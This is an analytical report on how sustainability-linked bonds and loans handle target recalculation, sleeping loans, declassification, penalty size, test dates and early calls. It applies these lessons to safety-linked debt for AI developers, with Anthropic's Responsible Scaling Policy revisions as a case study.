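Bond issuers can often decide for themselves whether to recalculate baselines or reset targets. Mayer Brown describes recalculation clauses as accepted practice, but also as a right for the issuer "to unilaterally amend" its KPIs or targets. Some newer bonds require the issuer to act in good faith, tell bondholders about the change and have an outside party verify that the new target is as material and ambitious as the old one. Of these requirements, only the outside verification gives anyone else a say in the change. The issuer may keep its detailed recalculation policy in a separate document, so investors should ask for the full rules to be included in the bond itself.

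Without such a clause, the issuer needs bondholders' consent to change a target. Latham & Watkins gives the example of a utility that planned to cut its emissions over seven years by building renewable plants and converting gas plants to hydrogen. If an energy crisis forced it to spend the money on securing gas supplies, it could ask bondholders for more time. As of May 2023, the law firm had not seen any issuer make such a request. A clause included at issue avoids the vote because investors agree to later changes under it when they buy the bond.

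Loans give lenders more say, though how much depends on the contract's wording. *ESG Adjustments*, from Law Insider's database of contract clauses, reproduces a US credit agreement that lets the borrower and a "Sustainability Structuring Agent" add KPIs after signing. The amendment takes effect on the fifth business day after the lenders receive it, unless an exception applies. Law Insider's *Common use of ESG Adjustments Clause in Contracts* includes a version that requires the consent of the "Required Lenders", usually those holding more than half of the loan. In an agreement with Koppers Holdings, also in Law Insider, a modification takes effect unless the required lenders object in writing.

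These rules can produce opposite results from the same vote. Suppose ten banks hold equal shares of a loan, and the borrower proposes an easier target. Three object and seven do not reply. The change takes effect under a clause like Koppers', but fails if the required lenders must consent.

The other lenders may not be able to rely on the bank that helped design the KPIs to check them. King & Spalding's *ESG and Sustainability-Linked Provisions in US Credit Agreements* lists, among the usual provisions, one stating that this coordinating bank has no duty to assess, monitor or validate the KPIs. Lenders that want someone to review a change to a baseline or target have to write that duty into the contract.

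### How a discretionary clause turns a miss into a pass

Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in its baseline year and promises to reach 80,000, a 20% cut. It then sells a factory that emitted 15,000 tonnes in the baseline year. If the target stays at 80,000, the remaining business, which emitted 85,000, needs to cut only 5,000 tonnes, or 5.9%. To preserve the original 20% cut, the parties would recalculate the target:

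new target = (100,000 − 15,000) × 80,000 / 100,000 = 68,000

| Emissions on the observation date | Cut by the remaining business | Target left at 80,000 | Target recalculated to 68,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | 0% | Missed | Missed |
| 78,000 | 8% | Met | Missed |
| 68,000 | 20% | Met | Met |

The contract should state the formula. Subtracting 15,000 from both the baseline and the target would lower the target to 65,000 and require the remaining business to cut 23.5%. The formula should also use the factory's emissions in the baseline year. If the factory's emissions had fallen to 10,000 by the time of the sale and the company subtracted that figure from the baseline, the target would be 72,000.

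If the clause says only that the issuer "may" recalculate after a significant sale or purchase, the company, with emissions of 78,000, would leave the target at 80,000 and meet it. It would miss the target if it had to recalculate. On a $500 million bond with a 25 bp step-up, not recalculating would save it $1.25 million a year in interest.

After a purchase, the company would choose to recalculate. If it bought a factory that emitted 15,000 tonnes in the baseline year instead of selling one, its baseline would rise to 115,000 tonnes and its target to 92,000. That adjustment is fair on its own, since the company still has to cut 20%. But if the company sold one factory and bought another with the same baseline emissions, recalculating for both deals would leave the target at 80,000 tonnes, while recalculating only for the purchase would raise it to 92,000. The company could then emit 91,000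 tonnes, a cut of 9%, and still meet the target.

An outside verifier might never catch this, because it checks the new target only when the issuer decides to recalculate. The clause should therefore require recalculation whenever deals change baseline emissions by more than a stated amount, such as 5%.

### Loans signed before anyone sets the targets

In a "sleeping" loan, the parties sign first and agree the targets later. Grosvenor Group, a UK property company, signed a revolving credit facility worth the equivalent of £1.1 billion without complete KPIs, according to GlobalCapital's *Grosvenor signs ‘sustainability-linked loan’ with no KPIs in place*. Turner reports in *Banks draw ire as sustainability-linked loan given with zero KPIs* that Grosvenor agreed to add them within 12 months. GlobalCapital's editorial *Banks are poor gatekeepers of essential sustainability standards* said the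 deal showed that lenders could not maintain the integrity of these loans.

In a sleeping loan, lenders negotiate the targets after they have committed the money, which weakens their position. Under the US clause that allows KPIs to be set after signing, the borrower is "entitled, but shall not be required" to set them. A borrower that never sets them keeps its ordinary margin.

In 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined the sustainability-linked loan market, which it does not regulate directly. Its concerns included sleeping loans, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Practice has since become stricter, according to Global Trade Review's *FCA hails ‘maturing’ market for sustainability-linked loans*.

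AI lenders may be tempted to sign loans before agreeing on targets because safety indicators are so unsettled. If they do, the contract should raise the interest rate if setting the targets takes too long. On a $1 billion loan, a 25 bp increase that begins after six months and lasts until the parties agree on targets would cost the developer about $208,000 a month.

### Annual resets and dropping the label

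Lenders can also reset targets every year. In August 2025 the FCA noted that some banks were helping borrowers set more challenging targets during the life of a loan, according to Slaughter and May (2025), a law firm. But a reset can discourage a borrower from doing well if this year's result determines next year's target. Suppose a developer takes 120 minutes to shut down an escaped agent, and the contract requires a 20% improvement on the previous result each year. If the developer cuts the time to 96 minutes in the first year, the next target is about 77 minutes, but if it cuts the time to 60, the next target is 48, so the developer has a reason to hold back. Setting all the targets at signing avoids this problem but makes them more likely to go out of date.

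If the parties cannot agree on a new target, the loan may lose its sustainability label, which lenders call declassification. This usually ends the margin adjustment too. JD Supra's *SLLs* compares the model loan terms of three trade associations, for Europe, the US and Asia-Pacific. In one approach, declassification happens only if lenders ask for it, while in another it is automatic if the parties cannot agree on an adjusted KPI or target. The borrower first pays a higher margin for a set period, and the adjustment then ends.

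That temporary charge matters because dropping the label can be cheaper than missing the target. On a $100 million loan with a 1% margin and a ratchet of 5 bp in each direction, the borrower pays 0.95% if it meets its targets, 1.05% if it misses them and 1% if the loan loses its label. A borrower expecting to miss would save $50,000 a year if the loan were declassified. With the same ratchet, it would save $7.5 million a year on a fully drawn $15 billion facility, the size of Anthropic's.

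One set of model terms suggests declassifying a loan if the borrower fails to deliver its annual performance certificate. Unless the contract also charges for a missing certificate, a borrower with bad results could gain by not sending one. In General Mills' bond, by contrast, a missing certificate would have triggered the step-up.

According to Slaughter and May, the FCA saw banks' growing willingness to declassify loans after a breach as a sign of higher standards. Declassification protects the label, but it can also release the borrower from the penalty. The law firm names no borrowers, and because loan terms are mostly private, outsiders cannot easily tell which effect is more common.

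### Anthropic's changes to its own framework

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If a safety-linked loan referred to the policy as amended, Anthropic could loosen its own target without asking the lender. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and another executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that elects most of its members. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between its launch in September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026 alone. Some revisions loosened particular requirements:

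| Revision | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Comprehensive assessments at three-month intervals | Six-month intervals | To avoid rushed tests |
| May 2025 | Security standard excluded only insiders working for a state | Also excluded other sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance received unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees receive them | To protect highly sensitive information |

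If a KPI refers to rules that the borrower can amend, an amendment could turn a miss into a pass, as Anthropic's October 2024 change shows. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). A KPI for punctual evaluations would have counted the delay as a miss before the amendment and a pass after it. The company reported the lapse itself, and its argument that rushed tests are worse is plausible. But a lender could not easily tell whether Anthropic changed the deadline because it was too short or because the company had missed it.

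The biggest change came on February 24, 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped this commitment but kept existing safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

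Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. It also gave three more specific reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Models approached the danger levels in the policy without clearly crossing them. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous.
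- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

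Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest policy is better than a pledge Anthropic would not keep, and they value the new requirement to publish regular risk reports. They still worry that the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

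Suppose a $1 billion loan signed in January 2026 had charged 25 basis points more interest if Anthropic deployed a model without the safeguards its policy required. If the loan referred to the policy as amended, the February revision of the policy would have removed much of what the clause could enforce. If it referred to the January version, Anthropic could still have been charged an extra $2.5 million a year.

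Freezing the old policy would also have kept its loopholes. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic had left the safeguards for later danger levels largely undefined, so a lender would have struggled to prove that any were missing.

### When a frozen standard goes out of date

A standard fixed at signing can become obsolete quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. The policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt on their own, but by October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level the policy had set, did not justify those safeguards. Under a loan with fixed terms, Anthropic would have continued to pay extra for not having them. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory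 trial to measure biological risk from AI models, but newer models are available by the time such studies finish.

Freezing the policy also leaves out later improvements. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports that cover some models used only inside the company, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an outside review of those reports. A lender bound to the 2025 version could not have tied its margin to either.

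A frozen threshold can even discourage a developer from admitting that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a crossing, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A loan whose interest rate rose after such a declaration would strengthen that incentive. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult", although it judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. No evidence shows that the difficulty caused the replacement, but a lender should have an outside evaluator decide when a model crosses a threshold.

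A drafter can combine a fixed standard with controlled updates:

> The standard is the list of safety commitments attached to this agreement. The developer may replace a commitment only if the required lenders consent and an evaluator whom the lenders appoint certifies that the new one reduces risk at least as much. No replacement applies to a test period that has already begun.

The clause covers individual commitments because a revision can tighten some parts of a policy while loosening others. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to unredacted risk reports, but it also promised to disclose every redaction in the public versions. An evaluator comparing the old and new policies as a whole could reasonably judge the new one either tighter or looser.

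The contract also needs a fallback in case a commitment becomes meaningless and the parties cannot agree on a replacement. Ending the adjustment would reward a developer for refusing every proposal, while charging the full penalty would let lenders profit by refusing. A smaller charge for a limited period would still put pressure mainly on the developer, but would give lenders less reason to stall than the full penalty. On $1 billion of debt, a charge of 10 basis points for six months would cost the developer $500,000. If the parties still had not agreed by then, the evaluator could choose the replacement.

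## Setting the size of the penalty

Of the 427 sustainability-linked bonds with a coupon step-up that Feldhütter and colleagues counted, 52% set the penalty at exactly 25 bp, 28% set it lower and 18% set it higher. No rule requires that figure. *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Lefournier, 2023) notes that ICMA's principles call for ambitious targets but set no minimum penalty, so an issuer can attach a trivial penalty to a demanding target.

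A larger step-up can also cost less than a smaller one if it applies only briefly. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, describe an €850 million bond that Holcim, the cement company, sold in November 2020. The bond's 0.5% coupon rises by 75 bp if Holcim misses a 2030 target for its emissions per tonne of cement products. The bond matures in 2031, so the higher rate would apply only briefly. If it applied for one year, Holcim would owe about €6.4 million, or roughly 7 bp a year averaged over the life of the bond, compared with 13.75 bp for General Mills' 25 bp step-up.

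Loan ratchets are smaller still. Kleymenova, Li and Li (2025), in *Banking on Sustainability*, cite a 2021 loan to the technology company Trimble with targets for emissions and workforce diversity. The margin can change by up to 5 bp. The facility fee, which a borrower pays on the whole commitment whether or not it draws the money, can change by up to 1 bp. On a $1 billion facility, those terms would be worth at most $600,000 a year to a company that had drawn all of it and $100,000 to one that had drawn nothing.

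These sums are small compared with large companies' total interest payments. The full penalties on General Mills' bond and loan would have added 0.52% to the $430.9 million of interest it paid in 2021. Enel missed an emissions target, which raised the coupons on ten of its bonds by 25 bp in April 2024. That cost €25 million a year, or about 0.44% of its interest expense. The step-up on General Mills' bond would have had to be about 430 bp for the bond alone to add 5% to the company's 2021 interest bill.

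### Whether issuers save more than they risk

Investors may accept a lower yield on a sustainability-linked bond from the day of sale, either because they value the label or because they might collect the step-up. An issuer that saves more than the largest penalty it could owe gains financially even if it ignores the target. Kölbel and Lambillon call this a "free lunch" and conclude that the average issuer got one.

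One study matched each sustainability-linked bond with an ordinary bond from the same issuer, in the same currency and with the same seniority (its place in the order of repayment if the issuer goes bankrupt). If several bonds qualified, it used the one closest in issue date, maturity and size. It then compared the two yields at issue. In the study's December 2022 draft, the average issuer saved $7.1 million and risked a penalty of $4.1 million, so it could miss its target and still keep $3 million.

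The estimates changed considerably between that draft and the one that Kölbel and Lambillon had circulated in January 2022:

| | January 2022 draft | December 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold up to | December 2021 | June 2022 |
| Matched pairs | 102 | 145 |
| Average saving | 29.2 bp | 9 bp, or 21.5 bp with controls |
| Average gain after paying the full penalty | $3.5 million | $3.0 million |
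| Larger step-up, larger saving? | Yes | No clear link |

The 9 bp saving is not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The 21.5 bp saving is significant and adjusts for differences between the two sales in interest rates and the issuer's credit risk. In the December draft, an issuer saved more on its first sustainability-linked bond than on later ones, while the size of the step-up made no clear difference. Kölbel and Lambillon infer that investors wanted the label and largely ignored the terms. If so, an issuer would gain nothing by offering a larger penalty.

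Feldhütter and colleagues reject the idea that these bonds give issuers a free lunch. They compared bonds from the same issuer on the same day in the secondary market, where investors trade bonds after the first sale. Suppose a company has a sustainability-linked bond with six years left, and ordinary bonds with five and eight years left that yield 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points more than the reference rate. An ordinary six-year bond should then yield about 1.1 points more. If the sustainability-linked bond yields only 1.05 points more, the difference is 5 bp.

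On average, sustainability-linked bonds traded 58 cents higher per $100 of face value than equivalent ordinary bonds, well below the total of about $1.04 that their step-ups could have paid investors. This premium shrank to roughly zero when Feldhütter and colleagues adjusted for how easily each bond trades. They also found that bonds with larger penalties had higher prices, as one would expect if investors read the terms.

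### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. In a later version of Kölbel and Lambillon's study, the sustainability-linked bonds were issued on average 528 days after the ordinary bonds they were paired with. Feldhütter and colleagues point out that the average issue date was March 2020 for the ordinary bonds, when Covid was unsettling markets, and September 2021 for the sustainability-linked bonds, when markets were much calmer. A company that paid 2.5% on an ordinary bond during the panic and 2.2% on a sustainability-linked bond afterwards would appear to have saved 30 bp by adding a sustainability target.

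The December draft shows how much timing matters. The 91 pairs from 2021 had an average saving of 31 bp, but the average for all 145 was only 9 bp. The other 54 pairs, 44 of them from the first half of 2022, must therefore have cost issuers about 28 bp more than their ordinary matches. Rising interest rates in 2022 probably explain much of this change, because they would have made a newer bond of any kind look expensive for its issuer beside an older one.

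The two teams also measured different things. Kölbel and Lambillon's yield gap combines the value of the label with what investors pay for the chance of extra interest. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) shows that ignoring the possible step-up overstates the issuer's saving by the size of the expected penalty. If investors accept a yield 5 bp lower because they expect step-ups worth 5 bp a year, the issuer saves nothing on average. This is a good reason not to treat the whole gap as a saving for the issuer. It weakens the free-lunch claim less, because that claim compares the saving with the full penalty.

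Feldhütter and colleagues' evidence has a different limitation. The bonds in their sample were on average more than a year old, but an issuer receives the price on the day of sale. Issuers could have overpriced their bonds at issue even if the secondary market later corrected the price.

Berrada and colleagues tested whether the bonds were fairly priced. They calculated what each bond would be worth if investors were certain to receive the step-up, and if they were certain not to. A fairly priced bond should sell between those two values. Of the 146 bonds they could test, 36% sold above the range and 53% below it, leaving only about a tenth inside. The test is rough because it relies on average yields for companies with the same rating, currency and industry, and Feldhütter and colleagues object that yields vary widely within a rating.

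Some of the overpricing was real, though, rather than measurement error. Bonds that looked more expensive at issue had lower returns over the next 20 trading days. When the issue was large relative to the company, overpricing was also associated with a better share price reaction, which suggests that some of the bondholders' money went to shareholders.

Some issuers, especially in 2021, may therefore have saved more in interest than the penalty could cost them. But the $7.1 million average depends on comparing bonds sold at very different times, and Kölbel and Lambillon found no significant saving on bonds sold in 2022. A drafter should not count on a saving for a new safety-linked bond.

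### What the label alone is worth

The label premium of 1.9 bp comes from 24 bonds whose investors can never collect the penalty. Feldhütter and colleagues used the characteristics of those bonds' issuers to estimate the premium on bonds that do pay investors a step-up, and got 1.18 bp.

Some borrowers may not get even that small saving. The label premium fell by about 1.6 bp for each notch lower the issuer's credit rating was. The average issuer of the 24 bonds was rated about A-, and Anthropic's BB+ rating from KBRA is about four notches lower. If that pattern held, Anthropic would get no label premium, but this is an extrapolation because hardly any of the issuers were rated below BBB and most of the largest were Japanese.

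Issuers with better ESG ratings than their industry peers also had smaller label premiums. Feldhütter and colleagues suggest that investors already pay more for such a company's ordinary bonds, so the label adds less to the price. If the same is true of safety, the developers with the best safety reputations might save the least by issuing a safety-linked bond.

### How large a penalty has to be to change behaviour

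Berrada and colleagues model a manager who can pay for an effort, such as installing cleaner equipment, that makes the company more likely to meet its target. The manager will make the effort only if

G(p₁ − p₀) / (1 + R) > f

Here G is the penalty, p₁ is the chance of meeting the target with the effort, p₀ is the chance without it, R is the interest rate over the period and f is the cost of the effort. The present value of the penalty, multiplied by how much the effort raises the chance of meeting the target, must exceed the cost of the effort.

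General Mills' bond carried a penalty of the usual size, which could justify little spending on emissions cuts. Doubling the pace of those cuts would have lowered the company's chance of missing its target from 31% to 7%. The interest step-up was worth about $5.8 million on the day of the sale, so reducing the chance of paying it by 24 percentage points justified spending at most $1.4 million. The faster pace would have prevented about a million tonnes of emissions over five years, so the penalty alone could justify spending no more than roughly $1.40 a tonne.

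A drafter can use the same condition to calculate the step-up needed. The table assumes a $500 million, ten-year bond with General Mills' schedule, under which the higher rate applies for the last five and a half years.

| Cost of the effort | Chances improve by 25 points | By 50 points | By 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 17 bp | 9 bp | 4 bp |
| $5 million | 86 bp | 43 bp | 22 bp |
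| $20 million | 345 bp | 172 bp | 86 bp |

A 25 bp step-up is enough to motivate inexpensive measures that greatly improve the company's chance of meeting the target. It is far too small to motivate an effort that costs $20 million, even if that effort would raise the chance from 0 to 1. No penalty can work on a target that the company would meet anyway, because p₁ and p₀ are then equal. For an AI developer, f would include revenue lost by delaying a release, which could make the standard step-up too small to matter.

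The label premium does not affect whether the issuer makes the effort, because the issuer keeps it either way. A lender that wants to reward good conduct should therefore make the discount depend on the result. In the model, lowering the interest payment for meeting the target has the same effect as raising it for missing the target.

If investors pay too much for the label, it can also become less informative. Suppose some companies care about their environmental record and others only about money. If investors' extra payment covers the cost of the effort, both kinds of company will issue sustainability-linked bonds. The bonds distinguish the committed companies only if those companies bear some of the cost themselves.

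Linking several debts to the same target can turn ordinary step-ups into a larger incentive. Each of Enel's ten bonds had a step-up of only 25 bp, but missing one target raised the interest on all of them, by a total of €25 million a year. A drafter should therefore add up every penalty that a single failure would trigger, including those owed to other lenders.

The model leaves out damage to reputation. A company that publicly misses its own target may lose customers, investors or political goodwill, and the loss could be far larger than the step-up. Berrada and colleagues found that after issuing, issuers reduced their emissions relative to revenue about 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies. They read this as consistent with penalties large enough for the average issuer. Reputation is a more plausible explanation, given how little the General Mills penalty would have paid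 for. Another is that companies already planning cuts may have been more likely to issue these bonds.

### Why issuers and investors avoid large penalties

If 25 bp is too little, the obvious remedy is a larger step-up. Lefournier argues that neither side would want one. He starts from the discount an issuer should get on its coupon if investors price the bond correctly:

discount ≈ p × step-up × share of the bond's life at the higher rate

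In this formula, p is the chance that the issuer misses the target. With an even chance of a miss and a 25 bp step-up for the last four years of a ten-year bond, the discount is 0.5 × 25 × 0.4, or 5 bp. Compared with an ordinary bond, the issuer pays 5 bp less if it meets the target and an average of 5 bp more over the bond's life if it misses, so the expected cost is the same.

A longer penalty period or a larger step-up raises the discount and the expected penalty by the same amount. Even an issuer that got the discount and avoided the penalty would save little. Lefournier considers a company that gets 80% of its funding from debt at 4% and 20% from shares on which investors require 12%, for an overall cost of capital of 5.60%. If all of its debt became 5 bp cheaper, the overall cost would fall to 5.56%. He doubts that any executive would approve a major investment for that saving.

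A 200 bp step-up would bring the discount to 40 bp, but the issuer would risk paying 40 bp more than on an ordinary bond. According to Lefournier, issuers would not accept that risk along with the bad publicity of a miss. Because the issuer can influence whether it misses the target, investors would assume a lower chance of a miss than the issuer does, and offer too small a discount for a target that really was difficult. He concludes that the market has settled on small step-ups and easy targets because those suit everyone.

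Lefournier seems too pessimistic in expecting investors to demand compensation for the uncertainty of the step-up. In the bonds that Feldhütter and colleagues studied, the possible penalties added about 52 cents to the price per $100 of face value, more than their expected value of about 30 cents if companies kept to their past pace. The gap was not statistically significant, but it was larger and significant when the researchers assumed that companies would try harder. One explanation is that the step-ups work as insurance, paying investors when the company's ESG record is worse than expected.

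Lefournier also judges the bond mainly by whether it makes borrowing cheaper. A lender trying to change conduct cares about the difference between what the issuer pays if it meets the target and what it pays if it misses, which his 200 bp example makes much larger. An issuer would pay €40 million over four years at that rate on €500 million. A large step-up may therefore change what a company does even if no choice of terms lowers its cost of capital much, but it would be hard to find a company that would agree to one.

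Loans have a further problem because the banks set the whole margin, not just the ratchet. Lefournier questions whether a 5 bp penalty means much to a borrower when the bank could have charged 100 bp more from the start. He regards these loans as a way for banks to win more profitable business. Kleymenova and colleagues' evidence fits that view. Banks that led sustainability-linked loans or advised on their targets tended to have larger shares of the lending market the following year, and the borrowers tended to be less risky.

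### The sums on a €500 million bond

Suppose a company sells €500 million of ten-year bonds, and the coupon rises by 25 bp for the last four years if the company misses its target. The penalty is €1.25 million a year, or €5 million in all unless the company repays early. If there is a 30% chance of missing the target, the expected penalty is €1.5 million.

If the label and the step-up together lower the coupon by 9 bp, the average before controls in Kölbel and Lambillon's December draft, the company saves €450,000 a year. If the coupon falls only by the label premium of 1.9 bp, it saves €95,000. But investors who expect a 30% chance of a step-up should also pay for that chance. By Lefournier's formula it is worth 0.3 × 25 × 0.4, or 3 bp a year, so a buyer who values both the label and the step-up would accept a coupon 4.9 bp lower. The table shows the company's gain or loss over ten years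 compared with an ordinary bond.

| | Coupon 9 bp lower | Coupon 1.9 bp lower | Coupon 4.9 bp lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met | +€4.5m | +€0.95m | +€2.45m |
| Target missed | −€0.5m | −€4.05m | −€2.55m |
| Average, with a 30% chance of a miss | +€3.0m | −€0.55m | +€0.95m |

With a saving of 9 bp, the issuer loses little by missing the target. The saving starts in the first year and the penalty only in the seventh, so discounting at 3% cuts the loss from €500,000 to about €50,000. With a saving above 10 bp, the issuer would come out ahead even if it missed the target. At the estimated 21.5 bp, it would be €5.75 million better off after paying the whole penalty.

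We cannot tell from the 9 bp column how much investors gave away. If they had allowed 3 bp for the expected step-up, they gave away only 6 bp, which is the €3 million average gain. The 1.9 bp column probably understates the company's saving, because that estimate comes from bonds whose investors could never receive the penalty. The 4.9 bp column is the most consistent of the three, and the company's average gain there equals the value of the label.

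In every column, the company is €5 million better off if it meets the target than if it misses. A more generous price at issue raises both results equally, so it doesn't change the company's incentive to meet the target. Doubling the step-up to 50 bp would raise the difference to €10 million, and investors who priced it correctly would lower the coupon by a further 3 bp in return. A company that privately thinks it has only a 10% chance of missing should welcome that trade, because it would save another €1.5 million in interest for an extra expected penalty of €500,000. If it refuses, the lender should ask whether it expects to meet the target.

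## Test dates and early repayment

On a €500 million ten-year bond, a 25 bp step-up that applies for the last four years costs the issuer €5 million. An earlier test would raise that total, while a later test or an early repayment could lower it to almost nothing.

### How the test date changes the penalty

The table gives the total penalty for three test dates. The middle column assumes that the higher rate starts as soon as the company misses its target. The last column allows a year for the company to report its result and for a new interest period to begin.

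| Test at the end of | Higher rate starts at once | Higher rate starts a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | €7.5m | €6.25m |
| Year 6 | €5m | €3.75m |
| Year 9 | €1.25m | Nothing |

With a year's delay between the test and the higher rate, the last bond matures on the day that rate would have started. A delay of about that length is normal. General Mills' bond, for example, left nearly eleven months between the test and the step-up date.

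Some issuers leave an even longer gap between the test and the first higher payment. NatWest's *Sustainability-Linked Bond flavours* describes a seven-year bond with a test at the end of 2025. If the issuer missed its target, investors would receive the first higher coupon in October 2027 and the last of four in October 2030. Other issuers have delayed the first higher payment by another year or more, left out the one at maturity, or capped the total. If the issuer of the seven-year bond delayed the first higher payment to 2029 and left out the last, investors would receive one higher coupon instead of four. Godemer also found caps and delays of several years among the largest bonds.

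### When issuers schedule their tests

In Ul Haq and Doumbia's sample of 208 bonds, tests for step-ups came on average 57.2% of the way through the bond's life. Tests for step-downs, which lower the coupon if the issuer meets its target, came on average 36% of the way through. On a ten-year bond, those averages fall in the sixth and fourth years, respectively.

Both patterns benefit issuers, since a late test shortens a penalty and an early one lengthens a reward. The timing gap shrank from 21 to 13 percentage points of the bond's life after Ul Haq and Doumbia adjusted for bond and issuer characteristics. The estimate is also based on only 19 step-downs, compared with 229 step-ups.

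An extra 25 bp of step-up was associated with a test date later by about 11% of the bond's life. On a ten-year bond with the average test date, a 25 bp step-up would apply for about 4.3 years. A 50 bp step-up with the correspondingly later test would apply for about 3.2 years, so doubling the rate would raise the total penalty by only about half. A drafter who negotiates a larger step-up should check that the test date has not moved later.

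Companies that emit more carbon dioxide also set later tests, but the difference is small. Each extra 10 million tonnes emitted per year was associated with a test date later by 0.5% to 1.3% of the bond's life, or about three to seven weeks on a ten-year bond. These estimates are based on at most 60 bonds.

### Repaying before the penalty bites

An issuer with a call option can also repay the bond early and stop paying the higher coupon. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that 65% of sustainability-linked bonds were callable, compared with 23% of corporate green bonds and 12% of conventional corporate bonds. Most of these options do little to help an issuer avoid a step-up. Issuers can use clean-up calls only in the last three months before maturity. A make-whole call requires the issuer to pay investors the present value of the remaining coupons, usually at the higher rate if it has missed the target.

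Leaving out those two types, 40 of the 208 bonds had a call that could reduce the penalty. Only 17 of the 40 required the issuer to pay a fee for calling the bond with its target unmet, and 3 required one if the call came before the test. The one-time fee averaged 15.4 bp of the principal, while the step-up averaged 31.2 bp a year. Braskem Idesa, a Mexican petrochemical company, agreed to a fee of about 0.2%, and Constellium, an aluminium producer, did not agree to any fee.

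A fee of 15.4 bp on the €500 million bond comes to €770,000. If the company misses a test at the end of year 6 and calls the bond immediately, it pays this fee instead of €5 million in step-ups, a saving of 85%. If the test came at the end of year 4, the company would already have paid two years of step-ups before a call at the end of year 6, so the miss would cost €3.27 million instead of €7.5 million. If the test were not until year 9, most contracts would charge nothing for a call in year 6, and nobody would learn whether the company had been on track to meet its target.

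These sums leave out the ordinary premium for calling a bond, which can be much larger. High-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade, often set the first call price at face value plus half the annual coupon. With a 5% coupon, that premium is €12.5 million on €500 million, so no company would pay it just to avoid €5 million of step-ups. The premium usually falls in stages to zero, so avoiding step-ups through early repayment is cheapest when the issuer can repay at face value soon after the test.

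### Whether issuers mean to escape

Speculative-grade (high-yield) issuers account for 75% of the bonds with a useful call option. Almost 46% of sustainability-linked bonds with such ratings had one, compared with 11% of investment-grade bonds. But Insight Investment's *Why high-yield debt issuers call bonds early* notes that most high-yield bonds include call dates and prices from the start. It lists ordinary reasons for using them, such as reducing debt, finding cheaper funding or changing the business. A call option in a high-yield sustainability-linked bond is therefore weak evidence of a plan to avoid the penalty.

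Ul Haq and Doumbia's figures partly support this reply. Issuers with larger step-ups were no more likely to include a useful call option after controlling for other differences between them. Bonds with only step-up penalties made up 74% of those with such an option and about 74% of the whole sample. A link between step-up-only penalties and the option appeared only after adjusting for the issuers' characteristics.

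The timing of the calls is more suspicious. In about a third of the step-up bonds with a useful call, the issuer could first use it in the six months after the test, more than in any other six-month period. Another 17.5% had a first call date more than six months after the test, which leaves roughly half with a first call date before it. An article by the two economists for IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, describes an "overwhelming proportion" within six months of the test, which is a stronger claim than the paper's figures suggest.

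Late tests can also be justified. A company that needs to rebuild its furnaces cannot show much progress after two years, and a 2030 target has to be tested in 2030. These reasons explain some late dates, but not why the issuer has no earlier target.

A company's reason for including a call option matters less to a lender than the option's effect. A company that included one only because its lawyers always do can still use it after missing a target. Ul Haq and Doumbia's sample ended in 2021, so they could not observe whether any issuer did this.

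### Bonds that issuers repaid early

No issuer is known to have called a bond to avoid a step-up. Latham & Watkins warns that the market generally takes a poor view of such calls, which may deter some companies. Two issuers retired sustainability-linked debt early, but their circumstances suggest other motives.

Public Power Corporation, the Greek electricity company, had a bond due in 2026 with an early test. According to Milbank, the law firm that advised the company, the coupon would rise by 50 bp from March 30, 2023 unless emissions had fallen by 40% by the end of 2022. They fell by 36%, according to Public Power Corporation's *Performance Report for the Sustainability-Linked Senior Notes due in 2026* (2023), and the coupon rose to 4.375%. Milbank (2025) reports that the company redeemed all €775 million of the bond in October 2025 with the proceeds of a green bond paying 4.25%. The company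 had paid the higher rate for about two and a half years by then, so it did not escape the step-up by redeeming early. The step-up did make refinancing look more attractive, because the new coupon was 12.5 bp below the stepped-up rate but 37.5 bp above the original one.

Forvia, a French car-parts maker then called Faurecia, came closer to the pattern that critics fear. In November 2022 it sold €700 million of 7.25% notes due in 2026, tied to a target of carbon neutrality in its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2025 (Faurecia, 2022). The test came so late that a higher rate could have applied for only a few months. In May 2024, before the target year began, Forvia bought back €250 million of the notes, mostly with money from new ordinary notes (Forvia, 2024).

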